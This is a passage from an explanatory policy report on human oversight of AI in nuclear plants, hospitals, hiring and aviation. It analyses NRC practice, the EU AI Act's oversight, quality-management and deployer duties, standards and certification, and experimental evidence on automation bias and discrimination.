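Much of the AI now entering plants may never face such a trial. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an IEEE Spectrum report that suppliers have offered AI to nearly all of the 94 American reactors this year, and that most have accepted. One product, launched in August, is a virtual assistant developed with industry groups. American rules let a plant make many changes without prior approval if they meet set criteria, and an assistant that only searches records might qualify. Such an assistant could still affect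 safety. If an engineer asks for earlier reports of corrosion and it finds only three of the five, the engineer may decide that a leak is new and can wait.

The regulator has the same problem with its own AI tools. The NRC's deputy chief AI officer said in June that AI was shortening the agency's reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). This is valuable if the time saved was clerical. But an examiner who reads an AI summary of a safety analysis may miss an assumption about the crew deep in the full document, and no integrated system validation covers the examiner's work.

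For new reactors, the NRC has focused on automation and autonomy in general. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) expect reactor operators to face the same quiet periods and sudden bursts of work that Kirwan predicts in aviation. They also warn that small staffs, and responsibilities shared between suppliers and operating companies, can strain coordination and culture. They describe guidance on autonomous operation as still under development.

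The NRC has made its reviews more flexible. Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new reactors finalised in March 2026, comes with guidance on matching the depth of a human factors review to the risk. NUREG-0711 was written for large water-cooled reactors, and a full NUREG-0711 review may be excessive for a small reactor that cools itself without pumps or operators. The guidance also allows for plants with no licensed operators.

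This is sensible if the reactor can stay safe without people, but the evidence for that comes from the applicant's analysis of possible accidents. If the analysis omits an accident in which somebody has to step in, the NRC may also shorten the review that would have checked whether anyone could. EASA's limit on critical AI has a similar weakness.

### Why other fields cannot simply copy it

The United States has a little over 50 nuclear power plants. The NRC will keep two resident inspectors at each, even after the 2026 changes, which takes a little more than 100 people. In the hospital survey from the previous section, about 1,580 hospitals used predictive models. Placing two inspectors at each would take more than 3,100 people, many of whom would need to understand both medicine and machine learning. Resident inspection would not work for cars, because they have no site where an inspector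 could be stationed.

Nuclear plants can also pay for scrutiny. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, through fees on the companies it regulates. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells its electricity for an assumed 40 dollars per megawatt-hour earns

1,000 × 24 × 40 = 960,000 dollars a day,

so its owner can afford a full simulator. A company with 20 employees and one program for reading scans cannot. The same income explains why owners resist shutting down for an inspection.

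The pace of change may be the hardest difference to overcome. A control room can stay much the same for decades, so one large validation remains useful for a long time. The small simulator trial of the air traffic assistant took 90 days, so a company that repeated it for every quarterly update of its model would be testing all year. NUREG-0711 lets a plant skip validation for minor changes that should have little effect on workload or errors. That effect is easy to judge when the plant moves a switch, but harder to judge for a retrained model, which can look identical on the screen and make different mistakes.

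Other authorities could still adopt the cheaper parts. Fixing the pass criteria before a trial and excluding the designers' colleagues from the test crews cost almost nothing, and the British condition on organisational change doesn't require a simulator. Under a similar rule, a hospital that wanted to replace its second radiologist with AI would first have to show who would catch the errors that radiologist now catches.

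## Human oversight and quality management in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use "high-risk" AI to assign capable people to oversee it, but has no rule like the British one on staffing changes at nuclear plants. The Act entered into force in August 2024, covers most industries and gives separate duties to *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an employer.

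A system can be high-risk because it has a safety function in a regulated product, such as a lift, or because it is itself a regulated product, such as some medical software. It can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, identifying people from camera images, or safety functions in road traffic and electricity supply.

### What an overseer must be able to do

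Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. According to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively" while it is in use. The provider must enable the overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
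- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

Article 14 names just one psychological bias, automation bias, and requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it, not that they resist it. A provider might try to meet this requirement with a paragraph in the manual, although wrong advice misled even trained doctors in the Pakistani trial. The bias also arises partly from the display, which the provider designs, and partly from the workload, which the deployer sets, so neither party can deal with it alone.

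The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance. A deployer may not act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities. The second check may add less than it seems to, because both people look at the same suggested match and can make the same mistake. Still, Article 14 specifies how many people must check only in this case, and not for a scan or a landing order.

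### The provider's organisation

Article 17 requires the provider to run a documented quality management system. The 13 items listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17* include design control, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The last is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff.

Some of these items match failures in earlier sections. Article 17 covers communication with authorities, which Cruise handled badly after its accident. An accountability framework at Uber would have shown an assessor that the head of operations was also the safety manager. But Article 17 does not require a safety manager to have relevant experience or to be independent of the people responsible for delivery. It mentions "resource management" but sets no staffing standard, and it does not mention production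 pressure or safety culture. Another article of the Act does extend EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches.

Since July 2026, Article 17 has stated more explicitly that small and medium-sized companies may implement the quality management system in proportion to their size, provided they keep the necessary rigour. This is reasonable, because a company with 20 employees does not need the paperwork of one with 20,000. An assessor should still remember that a small company can sell its software to hundreds of hospitals.

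### One program in one hospital

Suppose that a company sells software that marks possible tumours on chest scans, and a hospital in Lyon buys it. Once the rules apply, the work divides roughly like this:

| Who | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| Company (provider) | Tests the software, designs the display so that radiologists can question and reject its marks, and writes the instructions | Collects data on performance, corrects faults and reports serious incidents |
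| Outside assessor | Checks the software, its oversight measures and the company's quality management | Audits the company periodically |
| Hospital (deployer) | Assigns radiologists with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and informs affected staff | Follows the instructions, monitors the software and keeps its logs for at least six months |
| Radiologist | Completes the training | Reads the scan and accepts or rejects each mark |

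The hospital's duties come from Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a hospital with reason to think that the software may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions must stop using it and, without undue delay, inform the company and the national authority. A radiologist might notice, for example, that the software misses tumours on images from a newly installed scanner. Michigan Medicine's committee switched off its sepsis alerts without any such obligation, but a hospital with a less active committee might need one.

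Article 26 is less clear about workload. If the hospital raises each radiologist's load from 60 to 100 scans per eight-hour shift because it decides that the software saves time, the time per scan falls from 8 minutes to 4.8. Article 26 requires the hospital to give radiologists "the necessary support", but leaves it free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An authority could object more easily if the instructions stated how long radiologists took per scan when the company tested the software. Without such a figure, the hospital can argue that 4.8 minutes is enough.

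Article 26 still requires training for the people who oversee high-risk systems, although lawmakers have relaxed the general duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of their staff's AI literacy, but they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

### Who checks, and from when

Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For some systems it involves a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the dates and some of the procedures.

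| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit scoring, electricity supply and most other uses in Annex III | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has followed the relevant European standards, or a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices, lifts and certain other products | Whoever assesses the product under its existing law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
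| Aircraft, cars, machinery and some other products | Whoever assesses them under the sector's own rules | Set by each sector (by 2 August 2028 for machinery) |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2027 for products. Lawmakers postponed them because the standards and national authorities were not ready.

As part of the assessment of a medical device, the notified body decides whether the company's quality management satisfies Article 17 (Annex VII, reproduced by Springlex). By contrast, the maker of a safety system for an electricity grid judges its own compliance, although a failure there could harm far more people than a medical device that misses a tumour. Self-assessment does spare providers the wait for one of the few qualified assessors.

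The Commission can also limit some of the Act's duties where product-specific laws protect people equally well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. The limits could affect human oversight and quality management, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26.

None of the assessment routes includes a check of the deployer before use. The Lyon hospital needs no certificate before it starts using the software, though a national authority can investigate it later. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

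Older systems may remain exempt from the rules for a long time. If a company puts a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of that model afterwards without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, but a private clinic could keep using tumour software marketed in July 2028 indefinitely. The exemption spares clinics from replacing equipment that works, but it also gives the manufacturer a reason not to fix a confusing display, because a major redesign would bring the whole system under the Act.

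### How the Act reaches aviation

Articles 14, 17 and 26 do not apply directly to high-risk AI in aircraft, because lawmakers left civil aviation's existing approval system in place. Article 108 instead amends the EU's basic aviation law. When the Commission adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 108*).

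Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act includes Article 14 on human oversight, along with the requirements on data, accuracy and risk management. Articles 17 and 26 are in Section 3, so Article 108 does not require the Commission to take them into account when it makes aviation rules. Article 108 has applied since 27 July 2026. It originally covered six articles of the aviation law, and the Omnibus added seven more, including those on flight operations, airports and air traffic controllers.

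Pilots will therefore benefit from Article 14 only through new aviation rules. EASA proposed its specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the same section of the Act. Omitting Articles 17 and 26 matters less in aviation than it would elsewhere, because aviation authorities already approve manufacturers and airlines and require many of them to have safety management systems.

It is harder to decide which systems count as safety components. Since the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A finished version of the landing-order assistant tested for Alicante airport would help controllers use the runway efficiently, so its status might depend on what happens when it fails. If its maker assumed that controllers would catch every dangerous order, it could argue that a malfunction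 endangers nobody. The assistant would then be exempt from the human oversight requirements, even though nobody had tested whether controllers would catch those orders. An authority could prevent this by assessing the danger as if nobody would intervene.

### A European standard and an international certificate

The Act's requirements are general, so companies need standards that explain how to meet them. If a company follows a *harmonised* standard, whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers.

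The European standards bodies have completed a quality management standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, they adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, "quality" can mean compliance with all of the Act's requirements for providers. Following the standard therefore helps to show that a company has procedures for obeying the law, but does not establish that its software is good.

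The standard for human oversight is further behind. The standards bodies have been preparing prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and oversight, but had not published it when they announced EN 18286 at the end of July. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written a guideline on Article 14, but following one country's guideline does not give a provider the legal presumption of conformity. Providers could therefore have an accepted way to organise their quality management before they have an accepted way to show that people can oversee their products.

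Many companies advertise a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI. To certify an organisation, an auditor checks that it has an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. The organisation chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a company could advertise its tumour software by mentioning a certificate that covers only its customer service chatbot.

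Even with the right scope, the certificate does not show that a particular system is accurate or that its users catch its errors, and it does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act. It can still help a hospital choose between suppliers, because a company that cannot show an auditor a risk assessment is unlikely to be able to provide one after an accident.

### A certificate built on measurements

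In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues describe a certification scheme that tests the AI system itself. They developed it with CertX, a Swiss certification company, after analysing 38 laws, standards and guidance documents. These documents set out what companies should achieve but not which tests to use. The researchers therefore identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and explainability, and chose 50 for trials. They tried their tools on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites.

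They argue for measurable properties largely on practical grounds. A measured result links a vague requirement, such as "robust", to something that a company and a certifier can both check. The tests can also run automatically whenever the code or data changes and leave a record of each version, which would help with frequently updated models.

The scheme also devotes 62 of its 139 objectives to human oversight. But it has only 65 ways of showing compliance with them, about one each, whereas the 36 objectives on reliability have 105, about three each. Forster and colleagues acknowledge that oversight is difficult to assess automatically and lacks established methods and metrics.

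Measuring only the software can give a misleading result. Suppose that the tumour software misses 10 per cent of tumours and radiologists catch 60 per cent of those, so 4 per cent of all tumours go unnoticed. A new version misses only 5 per cent, but radiologists trust it more and catch just 20 per cent of its misses. The proportion that goes unnoticed is

0.05 × 0.80 = 4 per cent,

the same as before. The automatic tests would report that the software's miss rate had halved, and only a test with radiologists would reveal that patients were no safer.

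### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules on human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 such policies and found that they relied on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which research suggests people do poorly.

He argues that this weak safeguard can also cause harm. If an oversight rule leads officials to believe that a person will catch the mistakes, they may adopt a flawed algorithm they would otherwise have rejected. When the algorithm then harms somebody, the agency and the supplier can blame the person who was supposed to be in control, even though that person had little power over its design.

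Green would put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

Green's argument concerns government agencies, but it also applies to some of the cases in earlier sections. Uber relied on one operator to watch the road, and prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company. But human oversight can work well when people have the skill and information they need. Pilots and controllers correct machines every day, so Green's evidence is a reason to test each arrangement rather than assume they all fail.

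### The hiring and lending experiment

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. In the hiring task, the applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In the lending task, they received money, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

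The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI adviser. The "generic" kind considered gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" kind ignored both. Its predictions were right about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 92 per cent for the generic kind, but these figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data.

In summer 2023, 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if a chosen applicant did more sums or repaid more money. Participants with an adviser saw how it rated each characteristic. The researchers told those with the generic adviser that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

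| Advice | Professionals | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 460 | Women favoured | Germans favoured |
| Fair AI | 474 | Preference for women disappeared | Bias not reduced |
| Generic AI | 477 | Men favoured | Germans favoured |

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic adviser as the fair one, but followed neither very closely. Even when an adviser rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

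This result is more awkward for Article 14 than simple over-reliance would have been. As the article envisages, the professionals could understand the advice, knew about the bias and often overrode the system, rejecting nearly half of its recommendations. They still passed on enough of its bias to turn a preference for women into one for men. A high rejection rate could therefore mislead a manager about how well oversight is working. To find out, the manager would have to check which recommendations people reject and whether they are right to do so.

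The experiment is limited as evidence about safety because the applicants' tasks were artificial, the average payment was about six euros or less, and nobody could be injured. Hiring errors can also be harder to detect than a missed tumour, which eventually becomes visible, because rejected applicants may never learn why they were turned down. The professionals' pay depended on performance and not on fairness, so they had a reason to follow the more accurate, discriminatory adviser. But real overseers often face the same conflict, for example when a hospital judges its radiologists by how many scans they read.

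### Capable overseers and how to test for them

In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, most put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving overseers such guidance and data on their own performance, letting them justify overrides, and monitoring the combined results of people and AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also recommends training and a company culture that prioritises fairness.

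These recommendations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. The medical trials provide firmer evidence for changing the work itself. In the Swedish screening trial, for instance, AI sent the riskiest scans to a second radiologist. There is still little direct evidence in hiring. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who compared human, AI and AI-assisted hiring decisions, note that few studies have measured how fair each type is.

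A defender of the Act can reply that Green and the Joint Research Centre show failures in a kind of oversight that the Act does not accept. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, and Article 26 requires overseers with competence, training, authority and support. An employee who routinely approves outputs without checking them would not satisfy either article. The Act also treats oversight as protection against the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data, so a provider cannot use human oversight to excuse a bad model.

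This answers the charge that the Act accepts anyone's mere presence as a safeguard, but it does not show how an assessor could recognise a capable overseer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies an unsolved problem in the lack of clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. Without such standards, a provider that assesses itself can describe a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias, and conclude that it has complied. Green's objection remains strong in those cases.

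It would be weaker if providers had to test overseers with planted errors and set the pass mark in advance, as American nuclear plants do for their control room trials. The Lyon hospital could then repeat a smaller version with its own radiologists at their normal workload. This would cost more than a checklist, and a small provider might need to share the trial with several customers. The Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, and these guidelines could recommend such a test before the main rules begin to apply in December 2027.
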